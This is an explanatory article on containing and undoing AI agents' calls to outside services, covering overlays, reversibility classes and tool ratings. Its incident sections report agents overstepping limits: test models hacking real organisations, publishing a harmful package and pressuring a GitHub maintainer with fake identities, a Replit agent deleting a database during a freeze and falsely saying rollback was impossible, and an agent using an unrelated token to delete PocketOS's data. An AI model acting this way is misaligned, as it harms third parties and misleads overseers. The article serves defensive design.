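# Sandboxing and undoing the calls that AI agents make to outside services

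## What happens when an AI agent calls an outside service?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts again on the results. Some tools only list the files in a folder. Others send a request over a network to an outside service, which is a system that someone else runs, such as a mail provider, a payment processor, a public archive or a company's chat application. A person can often undo an agent's changes to a local folder by restoring a saved copy, but can undo its actions on an outside service only in the ways that the service allows, if it allows any.

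The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, acknowledges this and, as a working definition, treats an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling external APIs or sending messages to other agents. An API (application programming interface) is the defined set of requests that a service accepts. The definition is loose, but it is useful for discussing how to undo an agent's actions, because an agent changes the world only through its tools.

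### From a prompt to a tool call

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. A separate program, the application, does that work and exchanges messages with the model in a loop. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides this loop into five steps. The application first sends the model the user's prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model may respond with a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments. If the user asks "What is the weather in Paris?", the call would name a weather tool and give Paris as the location. The application then runs its own code for that tool and sends the output back to the model. Finally, the model either answers the user or produces more tool calls, and the loop repeats for as long as the task requires.

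The model only proposes a tool call, and nothing happens until ordinary code in the application runs it. Before then, the developer can inspect, delay or refuse the call. This matters because a tool call looks much the same whatever it does. The tools that OpenAI suggests a developer might offer include one that fetches today's weather and one that issues refunds for lost orders, and calls to both reach the application as a name and some arguments.

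Some tool calls stay on the machine, but those that reach an outside service are hard to undo. Here, a call means one request from the agent to an outside service, together with the response.

An agent can also write a script, a short program that the application then runs as a whole. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in its design for a shell that accepts plain English. A shell is the program through which people give commands to an operating system. The paper argues that if a model issues system operations or mouse clicks one at a time, a user can hardly work out afterwards what went wrong, and the same prompt may lead to different actions the next time. People can read a script, software can analyse it, and it runs again predictably even if the model would not have written it the same way twice. However, one script can contain a great many calls. A three-line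 loop may send thousands of requests before the model, or anyone else, looks at a result.

### What a request and its response contain

Many APIs run over HTTP, the protocol of the World Wide Web. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines every message as either a request or a response. A request contains the target's address and a method, which is a word for the requested action. It may also include header fields with further details, and content such as the text of an email. The response contains a status code, its own header fields and usually some content. The client uses these to determine whether the request succeeded.

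A request's HTTP method is a first hint about what the request will do. According to MDN's *HTTP request methods*, a reference page for web developers, a GET request should only retrieve data, a POST request submits data and often changes state on the server, and a DELETE request removes the resource at the given address. The page lists GET as "safe" and POST and DELETE as not safe.

These conventions describe intent. HTTP hides how a service works inside, so Fielding and colleagues can define the protocol only by the syntax of the messages, their intent and the behaviour that each side should expect of the other. They cannot require that a successful change stay visible after the response that reports it, since other clients may be acting on the same resource at the same time.

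An agent learns about external state, the data and conditions held outside the machine it runs on, only through the responses it receives. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents recover from failures, formally models each use of a tool as producing a return that the agent can read and, separately, a side effect on remote resources such as database rows or account balances. The return may not reflect the side effect. For example, if the connection drops after the service has made the change but before the confirmation arrives, the agent receives an error message for an action that succeeded.

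### The weather archive and the team channel

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find the highest temperature of each year from 2015 to 2019 in the public weather archive and post the result in their team channel.

The first half of this request has a well-known solution. Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues (2020), in *PaSh*, a paper on making shell scripts run faster, use as their running example a script for the archive of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. For each year the script fetches an index, picks out the names of the compressed data files and downloads them one by one. It decompresses them and cuts out the few characters in each line that hold the temperature. Then it throws away bogus readings, which carry the mark 999, sorts what remains from highest to lowest and keeps the top line. The data-processing core fits into 165 characters. (The script fetches its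 files over FTP, an older protocol than HTTP, but the exchange is still one of requests and responses.)

An agent with the same task would write and run something similar. The second half of the request then needs one more call, a POST to the chat service's API with the channel name and message text.

| Step | Local state | External state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the script | Changes: a new file | No contact |
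| The script fetches the indexes and data files | Changes: data arrives | Reads |
| The script decompresses, filters and sorts | Changes: working data and a result | No contact |
| The agent posts the result to the channel | Hardly changes: the agent records the response | Changes |

Only the action in the last row is meant to change anything outside the user's machine. The downloads can also send information out, because a read request is itself a message that leaves the machine, and its address and other fields can contain information.

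Suppose the agent makes a small mistake and leaves out the filter for bogus readings. The script still runs without reporting an error, but because it sorts from high to low, error codes come first and one is recorded as each year's "highest temperature". The harm depends on how far the mistake has spread before someone notices.

### Containing an action and reversing it

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what a program can read, change or reach. Gyawali and colleagues' sandbox limits the damage that bad code can do while it runs, and lets the user undo an operation afterwards. Containment and reversibility are different properties, though people often speak of "sandboxing" as if they were one. An action is contained if it cannot reach anything beyond a set boundary, and reversible if someone can remove its effects.

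The sorting step is easy to sandbox and undo. If it runs without network access in a folder that nothing else uses, correcting a wrong result only requires deleting it and running the step again.

Suppose instead that the script overwrites last month's file with its result, in a folder the whole office shares, and the system keeps the old version. The change is reversible, because the user can restore the old file, but it is not contained. Until the user restores the file, a colleague's spreadsheet may be reading error codes as temperatures.

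The post to the team channel, by contrast, can be fairly tightly contained but impossible to undo fully. The user might give the agent a credential that works only for that channel, so that it cannot write to other channels, send mail or touch a bank account. The wrong figures still reach everyone who reads the channel, and no limit on the credential can make those people forget them. The chat service enforces that limit, not the sandbox on the user's machine. Once the request has left the machine, the service alone determines what happens next, including whether twenty phones get a notification. A sandbox that cut off the network altogether would contain everything, but it would also make the task impossible, since the agent needs the network to get the weather data.

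Restoration, the stronger of two kinds of reversal, returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the call. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that sorts agents' tools by how recoverable their effects are, sets three requirements for restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full; whoever is acting must already be able to write it back without another person's intervention; and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For the wrong message, the earlier state is the channel without it, and many chat services let an author delete a post. But once a colleague has read the figures, deleting the post leaves the colleague misinformed. This effect is called disclosure, because information has reached someone else and no later action can make it unknown again.

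Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one and may leave a remainder. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. In the weather case, the agent would post a correction, leaving two messages in the channel where there should have been one. That may be good enough. But Waghmare and Sufi warn that the existence of a refund or delete operation does not show that all the consequences are bounded. Even when they had a tool create a table in a small local database and then drop it, an empty internal bookkeeping table stayed behind.

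Rewinding the agent is possible but does not help much, because its changes to outside services stay in place. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents whose users change their minds midway, divides an agent's state into what it has in its context and what it has changed in the world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, because the context is just data, but it cannot always reverse changes in the world. Rewinding the agent to the moment before it posted a message removes the message from its context, but the channel still displays it.

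Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them from the context of each call. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are weak evidence about office work. The researchers could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and they treat the 73% as an upper bound because their checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and sampling individual calls gives extra weight to jobs that consist of many small file edits. Even if the 0.8% figure is accurate, an agent would make about eight irreversible calls in every thousand, and a busy agent makes a thousand calls quickly.

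### Before the call, while it waits, and after it

Every action has a commit, the point at which someone releases or keeps the action and gives up the option to discard it. For a local file, the user can delay the commit. In the NaSh design, the system keeps what it needs to undo an operation until the user either aborts, which undoes it, or commits, which frees the storage and makes the change final. For a call to an outside service, sending the request is often the commit, even if nobody thought of it as one.

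A designer can step in at three moments. Before the call, the designer can restrict which services and credentials the agent has, or have someone read the script. While the call is held back, the request is complete but has not left the machine, so a person or a program can check the actual recipient and text. After the call, the only options are to inspect the outcome and then, where the service permits it, restore the earlier state or compensate for the change. In the weather example, these measures would be a credential for one channel, a draft message that waits for the user, and a correction.

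Two papers frame the problem this way for language-model agents. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source runtime they built around the third moment. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the outcome of an action than to judge code in advance, and that users can wait for the outcome if they can undo the action or at least limit the harm. A user might, for example, accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but still keep it away from their bank account. They concede that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better. Gyawali and colleagues lean towards the earlier moments for anything that leaves the machine. They propose asking the user before API calls go out, because the calls are hard to sandbox or undo and may leak private information. This is only a proposal, made in a discussion of open problems.

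The two positions differ less than they seem to when the computing is local and only the last step sends a message to other people. The agent can run the whole analysis first and show the user the figures while the message to the channel is still a draft. Someone who would never spot a missing filter in shell code will probably notice a reported high of 999 degrees for 2017. The user can therefore judge an outcome, as Patil and colleagues recommend, before the agent makes the one call that nobody can fully undo.

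## What can a sandbox contain, and what gets past it?

While the message to the team channel waits as a draft, the rest of the weather script can run fairly safely in a sandbox. On Linux, sandboxes are usually built from namespaces, an operating system feature that gives a program its own view of some resource. A program in a new process namespace sees only the processes inside it, so it cannot shut down the user's text editor. In a new user namespace, it may have an administrator's powers, but not over the rest of the machine. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside, so a program in it that tries to reach the weather archive gets an error.

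A container combines several namespaces with a set of files and, usually, limits on memory and processor time. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which leaves a program fewer ways to escape. It takes more memory than a container and starts more slowly.

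Both contain a program, but neither by itself keeps the old version of a file that the program overwrites in the user's folder.

### Keeping changes in a layer

To undo changes to files, the sandbox has to keep the old and new versions apart. An overlay file system does this by placing a writable layer on top of a base of existing files. When a program changes a file, the new version goes into the layer and the base stays the same. When the program reads a file, it gets the version in the layer if there is one, and otherwise the version in the base. The container systems Docker and LXC use overlays.

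Gyawali and colleagues considered giving each command in NaSh, their shell for plain English, its own overlay. If the user only asked for a search, the shell could discard the overlay afterwards, along with any temporary files. If the user asked for a change, the shell would keep the overlay until the user decided whether to commit it, which would copy its contents into the base, or abort and discard it.

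They rejected this design mainly because the user would have to commit a change, and lose the ability to undo it, before using the result. The user's spreadsheet program, for example, runs outside the layer and would not find the new temperatures until the user committed them. People often notice a mistake only after they have used a result for a while. Layers also accumulate, and each one slows down the search for a file. Finally, some Linux settings are special files, and a changed version has no effect while it sits in an overlay.

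### The inverse overlay

NaSh's alternative keeps the old version in a stash and puts the new one in the real folder. Suppose the weather script is about to overwrite last month's results. The sandbox first puts the old file in a stash that belongs to this one command, then puts the new file in the real folder, where every other program can see it. The user carries on working, perhaps for weeks. If the figures are right, the user commits and the shell deletes the stash. If they are error codes, the user aborts and the shell puts the old file back.

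The two designs differ most once a user has run many commands without deciding on any of them. After ten uncommitted commands, they compare as follows:

| | Ordinary overlay | Inverse overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a file | The system searches up to ten layers, then the base | The system looks in the real folder |
| What other programs see | The files as they were before the first command | The files as they are after the tenth |
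| Disk use | The original files and up to ten layers of new versions | The current files and up to ten stashes of old versions |
| Work to commit | Copying the new versions into the base | Deleting the stashes |
| Work to abort | Deleting the layers | Copying the old versions back |

The two designs use about the same amount of disk space. If all ten commands overwrote one file, either design would hold eleven versions of it. But with the inverse overlay, committing takes little work and aborting takes a lot, which suits people who keep most of their changes. When space runs short, the shell could commit the oldest commands automatically, as a computer might empty its recycle bin. The user would then lose the chance to undo those commands, possibly without noticing.

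A user could also undo the third command and keep the seven after it, which is convenient but can cause conflicts. If the third and seventh commands changed the same file, restoring the version from before the third would erase the seventh's change too. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving files version numbers so that the shell can detect this kind of conflict and ask the user. Other conflicts are harder to detect. If one command installs a software package and a later one installs a second package that depends on it, undoing only the first command leaves the second package without its dependency.

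The inverse overlay also provides less containment than an ordinary overlay, because other programs can read a wrong file immediately rather than only after the commit.

NaSh is a design paper and contains no measurements. It predicts that its sandbox will have less overhead than a tool that uses stacked overlays, a tool that intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system, and GoEx, Patil and colleagues' runtime, which scans the file system for changes. The argument is reasonable, but only a working system could show how much time the stashing takes, for instance when a script changes one line in a very large file.

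### Where the stash ends

An inverse overlay works because the sandbox sits between the program and the disk, where it can save the old version of a file before the new one replaces it and restore it later. It can do neither for the chat service, because the message goes into a database on the chat company's machines and the sandbox never had a copy of that database's earlier contents. The user's side has only a record of the request and the response. Returning a program to an earlier state does not retract output it has already sent, a difficulty systems researchers have long known as the output commit problem.

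Recovery tools made for agents have the same limit. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can return an agent and its working folder to an earlier checkpoint but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

The gap also affects what the user sees. NaSh would use the stashes to compile a summary of every file that a command added, changed or deleted. For the weather task, the summary would list the downloads and the new results file, but not the message to the team channel, because posting it changes no file that matters.

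So the sandbox controls an outside call mainly by blocking it. NaSh would block the network by default and let the user open it for particular commands, such as one that downloads a public dataset. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that this control is coarse, because a command gets either all API calls or none. The weather script fails at its first download if the network is closed, but opening the network lets the download command reach any service on the internet and do whatever its credentials allow there.

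Even a simple on/off switch for the network helps if the user sets it separately for each command. The user can turn the network on for the downloads, off while the script sorts the data, and on again for the final post. While the network is off, a mistake in the sorting code cannot send anything out.

### Lists of permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations gives finer control than turning network access on or off. All traffic from the sandbox passes through a firewall or a proxy (a program that relays requests), which blocks any request to a destination that isn't on the list. The weather task would need two entries, one for the archive and one for the chat service. If the agent mistyped an address, or followed a link that someone had planted in a data file, the request would be blocked. The agent couldn't reach the user's bank even if it had obtained the password.

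The list controls where a request goes but not what it does there. Reading a channel, posting to it, posting to the whole company and deleting a colleague's message may all involve the same host, and encryption usually hides the difference from the proxy. The list also does not stop a download request from carrying private text to a permitted host. The one-channel credential is a better defence against a misdirected post.

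Sites that accept material from the public are especially awkward. An analyst's script may well need a library from a code-hosting site such as GitHub, so the analyst would put the site on the list. But people also use the site to publish code, open accounts and write to one another. Unless a further check distinguishes between requests, a script that is allowed to reach the site for a download is also allowed to reach it for these other purposes.

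A permitted service can also have flaws. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that models in one of its security tests had no direct internet access, only a permitted service for installing software packages, and that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service.

### When test environments had live internet access

Several other tests of hacking ability in 2026 went wrong without any such flaw, because the environments had live internet access. In these tests, testers ask a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They often switch off some of the usual safeguards against misuse to see what the model can do. The network settings therefore largely determined whether the models could reach real systems.

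Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was the first report from a developer about its own models in such an open environment. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

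The models affected real systems. At one company, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, a model published a harmful software package that stayed on a public registry for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

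The tests came from Irregular, an outside supplier that several AI developers use. Its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the main case to a fictional company name that happened to match a real internet domain. The instructions gave the models the correct internal addresses for the simulated target. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

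The same supplier had tested other developers' models. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise, and that the supplier had found no effects beyond that site's own data. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds a Meta model to the list. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google had confirmed three break-ins by a Gemini model during a test in May.

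The test environments were meant to be cut off from the internet but weren't, and the only safeguard in place of that boundary was a sentence in the prompt, so the incidents didn't require defeating a sandbox. Anthropic at first described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. But it still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right for these tests, because a closed network would have stopped a model whether it was reckless or merely confused.

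The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a different problem because it had opened the network on purpose. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, inside virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, a Claude model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

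No agent escaped its virtual machine, and AISI found that none had tried. They used the connection they had instead. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant.

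A list of permitted destinations might not have prevented that attempt, because the most serious requests went to GitHub, which AISI might have allowed as a source of tools. AISI already used finer network controls in its other tests and is now adding them to these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

The harm an open connection allows also depends on the model, so it is hard to judge in advance. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later restarted the run repeatedly from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13%. An operator who had tested the same settings with one of those three models might well have concluded that the settings were safe.

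These figures don't measure how often an agent with a weather script would do something harmful. The models had been told to attack and ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the difficulty of cleaning up the effects does carry over to ordinary use. Deleting every virtual machine the testers had used would not restore any records at the company that lost them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. AISI discovered its incident within days, but still needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the people they had contacted.

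## Why can the effects of a call not simply be reversed?

AISI needed GitHub's help because the changes were on GitHub's machines, and AISI could restore only its own machines. Systems researchers ran into the same limit decades before AI agents, with programs that restart from a saved copy after a crash.

### Output that has already left

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews how a group of programs that exchange messages can recover from a crash. Each program saves checkpoints and returns to one when something fails. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before the message. B now holds a message that A has no record of sending. So B has to go back as well, which may force a third program back, and in the worst case every program returns to the start and loses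 all its work.

Rolling back is tedious but possible as long as every program takes part. But a printer cannot take back a character, and a cash machine cannot recover notes from a customer. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore model everything outside the system as one special process that never rolls back. Before the system sends anything to that process, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it is sending, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, which their survey traces to work from 1985. Because output cannot be retracted in this model, the system must avoid returning to a state that contradicts what the outside world has already seen. Output therefore has to wait while the system saves its records.

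The model is stricter than real life in one respect, because some services can reverse the effects of a call. A printer cannot undo a printed page, but a chat service keeps its own records and will often delete a message on request. The agent's user needs to know which effects a service can reverse, and for whom.

Database researchers had a vocabulary for this by 1981. A transaction is a group of actions of which either all take effect or none do. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions inside a transaction into three kinds:

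- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones that the system can and must undo if the transaction fails. It writes the old value to a log so that it can put it back.
- Real actions are ones that nobody can undo. Gray's examples involve cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

Gray compares the transaction log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back out, but this did not bring the Minotaur back to life. A real action cannot be undone, so Gray's system delays it until the transaction commits.

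Whether an action is protected depends on which party is trying to undo it. Gray describes a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer. Each booking is a complete transaction for the company that takes it. While the airline's database is still processing the booking, the airline can abort it without leaving a trace. Once the booking is complete, the travel agent cannot abort it and can only cancel it with another transaction.

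By the time an AI agent receives a response, the service has often committed the change. Waghmare and Sufi observed this even with SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single local file. A tool updated a row and committed the update before returning its response, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to undo.

### A deleted record, a payment and a message

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record, the power to write it back and no outside observer. Calls differ considerably in which of these requirements they meet.

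If an agent deletes a customer's record from a company database, the record can be fully restored only from a complete copy made before the deletion, and such a copy may not exist. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same systems, therefore requires every tool that changes something to have three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves whatever an undo will need, the second carries out the action, and the third reverses it. For a command that deletes a whole database, the first part would save the database's structure and all its rows.

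Even if the agent has a copy of a deleted record, it still needs permission to write the record back, and a credential that allows deletion may not allow writing. Delay can also make a deletion harder to undo. If the agent restores the record within a minute, probably nobody has noticed. If the record is missing overnight, a scheduled program may have cancelled the customer's deliveries, and restoring the record will not reinstate them.

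Both parties' banks record the balances from before a payment, so the information needed to reverse it exists, but the payer cannot take the money back out of the payee's account. A refund compensates for the payment rather than undoing it. It needs the payee or the payment company to cooperate, and a fee may not be refunded.

Designers disagree about how far a refund reverses a payment. *CoAgent* treats payments, like external email, as operations that cannot be reversed at all, and delays them until the other agents whose work might still affect them have committed. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's calls before they run, instead scores each possible remedy between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, a weight attached to the rule that describes it. A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the weight of what the compensation fails to recover. An external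 side effect scores 0. If *w* is 1 and *l* is 0.1, a refund scores 0.9, so whether a payment is rated nearly reversible or entirely irreversible depends on the designer's judgement about whether to enter it as compensable or as an external side effect.

The wrong temperatures in the team channel fail only the third requirement, because colleagues may have read the post. *L3M* (2026), a program for running agents and their tools, gives such effects a separate label, "agent-reversible", which means that it can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the effect.

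An operator can arrange copies and permissions in advance but can't stop other people from looking at what a call created before it is deleted, and the service may not report who has looked. A successful delete request alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent has restored anything.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested policy for how much an agent may do without asking:

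| Class | Name | What the class covers | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside | The agent acts alone |
| R1 | Restorable | The call meets all three requirements for restoration | The agent acts, then tells the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | The agent asks, or stays within a budget that someone approved |
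| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access and availability also belong here | The agent asks every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | The agent never acts alone |

A call with several effects gets the highest class among them, and an unknown tool starts at R4. The class describes a call that works as requested, so it does not cover a tool that malfunctions. It also does not measure severity, since a compensable payment could still ruin someone before the refund arrives.

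The software that applies the classes is more lenient than the table. By default it asks a person about R2, R3 and R4 alike, so a person can approve an R4 call, and for R0 and R1 it leaves the existing permissions of the agent's application in force. (Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs to count how often it would interrupt someone.)

Sometimes the class depends on a call's arguments. One database tool may accept queries that read data and others that write it. A query that begins with SELECT normally reads, but it can invoke a function that changes data, so the first word isn't enough to place it in R0. An operator can also lower a call's class by saving the earlier state, unless the call discloses information. If the operator's software confirms that it has copied a private file before the agent edits it, the edit can count as R1. If the copying fails, the higher class applies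 again.

A call that deliberately delivers content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But if a call changes something and sends a notification as a by-product, its class depends only on whether someone can reverse the change. Editing a shared document could then be R1 even though the edit emails everyone who follows the document. A reviewer who counts the email will rate the edit higher, and Waghmare and Sufi accept that their wording allows this.

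### Rating 536 tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which programs called servers offer tools to an agent's application. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 such servers. They placed 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Most of the tools only read data, but by this rating over half of the other 203 are irreversible and fewer than one in six are restorable.

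The registry counts the tools on offer, not how often agents use them, so its figures need not conflict with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. An agent may call a search tool a thousand times for each email it sends. The registry's ratings are also drafts that its authors made with AI assistance, by judging what each tool would do rather than watching the tools in use.

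The protocol lets a server attach hints to a tool, including whether it only reads, is destructive or deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Under the specification, applications should not trust these hints unless they trust the server. Even accurate hints leave out most of what matters for undoing a call, such as who may restore the earlier state, at what cost and for how long.

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes by a fixed rule. A read-only tool becomes R0 and any other open-world tool R4. The remaining tools become R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class for 85 of these tools and the lower class for 33. Because the hints cannot express compensation, all 13 tools in the comparison that the registry classes as compensable received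 a different class.

For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the software asks a person. If it followed the hints, the software would ask about 41 tools that it would let through under the registry's ratings, and it would let through 20 that it would stop under those ratings. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint but an irreversible rating in the registry. The comparison can't show which is right about these ten, because it only checks one set of claims against another.

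The only check on the registry's labels is weak. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a selection of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. An AI system had proposed 139 of those ratings, which he approved in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

Most of the matches were at the two ends of the scale. Among tools that the registry had placed in R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 in the three classes between. Of the 31 tools that the registry had classed as restorable, the review left one in that class and moved the other 30 up.

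Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, which seems right. There was only one reviewer, he was not independent, and at least one of the AI system's proposals was plainly wrong because it overlooked that a tool could write a file. Still, the pattern makes sense, because it is fairly easy to see that a tool only reads or that it publishes something. It is much harder to tell from a tool's description whether recovery will need another person or whether an outsider will have seen the change. But the software starts to ask for approval at the line between R1 and R2, and the review would move nearly every restorable tool to the other side of that line.

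### Restoring the old state over someone's later work

Even with a complete copy and full permission, an undo can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited the same file, and the test program tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

Restoring the saved copy returned the file exactly to its starting state, which erased the colleague's work every time. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to deal with. The third method compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, and merged them. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line.

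The same thing happened with a database. A tool created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that only compared the state before and after would count the undo as a success.

The experiments also covered Git, which stores a project's history as a chain of saved versions. The documented way to undo a save is to step back one version. But if a colleague has saved another version after the agent's, this removes the colleague's version from the chain and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file did survive on the disk. When the agent saved in the middle of merging two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to record that a merge is under way. The registry had rated this tool R1, so that rating needs at least one condition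 attached.

A narrower undo that first checked the current value worked better. After a tool changed one row of a database, the test program restored the old value only if the row still held the tool's value. This left a colleague's changes to other rows alone, and if the colleague had changed the same row, the program did nothing.

Gray warned in 1981 that undoing one transaction should not undo a later one, and for numbers he suggested recording the change instead of the old value. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 10 to a stock count of 50, and a colleague then adds 5 for a real delivery. Restoring the old value of 50 loses the delivery, while subtracting 10 gives the correct count of 55. Gray added that no one knew how far this method could be generalised, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a paragraph of text.

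These experiments show that such losses can happen, but they do not measure how often. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims and used invented data on a local machine. They had the agent and the colleague take turns, whereas real colleagues may write at the same moment as the undo. The software that assigns the classes does not include the recovery procedures, which they wrote for the tests. On an outside service, an agent could make the same checks only if the API let it read the current value and make its write conditional on that value.

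A tool's name can also be a poor guide to whether a call can be reversed. In tests that closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost text in a richer editor.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that also hosts its customers' applications. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, then told him that a rollback would not work. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent said recovery was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback did work.

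Replit's documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback covers, as The Stack points out. The agent generated its reply without checking the saved copies. A user in Lemkin's position would do better to read the documentation or ask the company before believing what an agent says about whether its damage can be undone. The documentation also warns that a rollback discards everything made after the checkpoint, so a rollback carries the same risk that restoring a saved copy did in the file experiments.

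In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, hit a problem with a credential during a routine task. It searched for another one and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full authority over the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. With one request, the agent deleted a volume (a virtual disk) that held the database and, by Crane's account, the backups. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

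Accounts of the recovery differ. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor the backups, and later restored the data "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. He says the backups only looked unavailable, because the deletion had carried over to them in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. He does not specify which copy Railway used, but a reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* mentions a snapshot. Crane has confirmed the recovery, but only Railway can know how close PocketOS came to losing everything.

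In both cases a copy of the data existed while the customer believed it was gone. Lemkin could run the rollback himself, but Crane could not reach Railway's disaster backups and had to wait for its staff, so that deletion would fall in R3 at best.

When someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway held the deletion for 48 hours and let the customer cancel it. A deletion requested through the API took effect at once. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay, and it also delays the deletion of backups. This rule change made the same request from the same agent much easier to reverse, so any registry rating of its reversibility from before the change would be out of date.

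The 48-hour grace period applies only when a volume is deleted, although wiping a volume or deleting a database's contents destroys the same data. In the forum thread, a customer who had deleted a database's contents from inside it, but not the volume, asked for the rescue that PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covers the loss of a volume. When muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked about a volume replaced by mistake, the answer was that a deleted volume has the grace period and a wiped one does not, and that ordinary backups exist only for customers who have turned them on.

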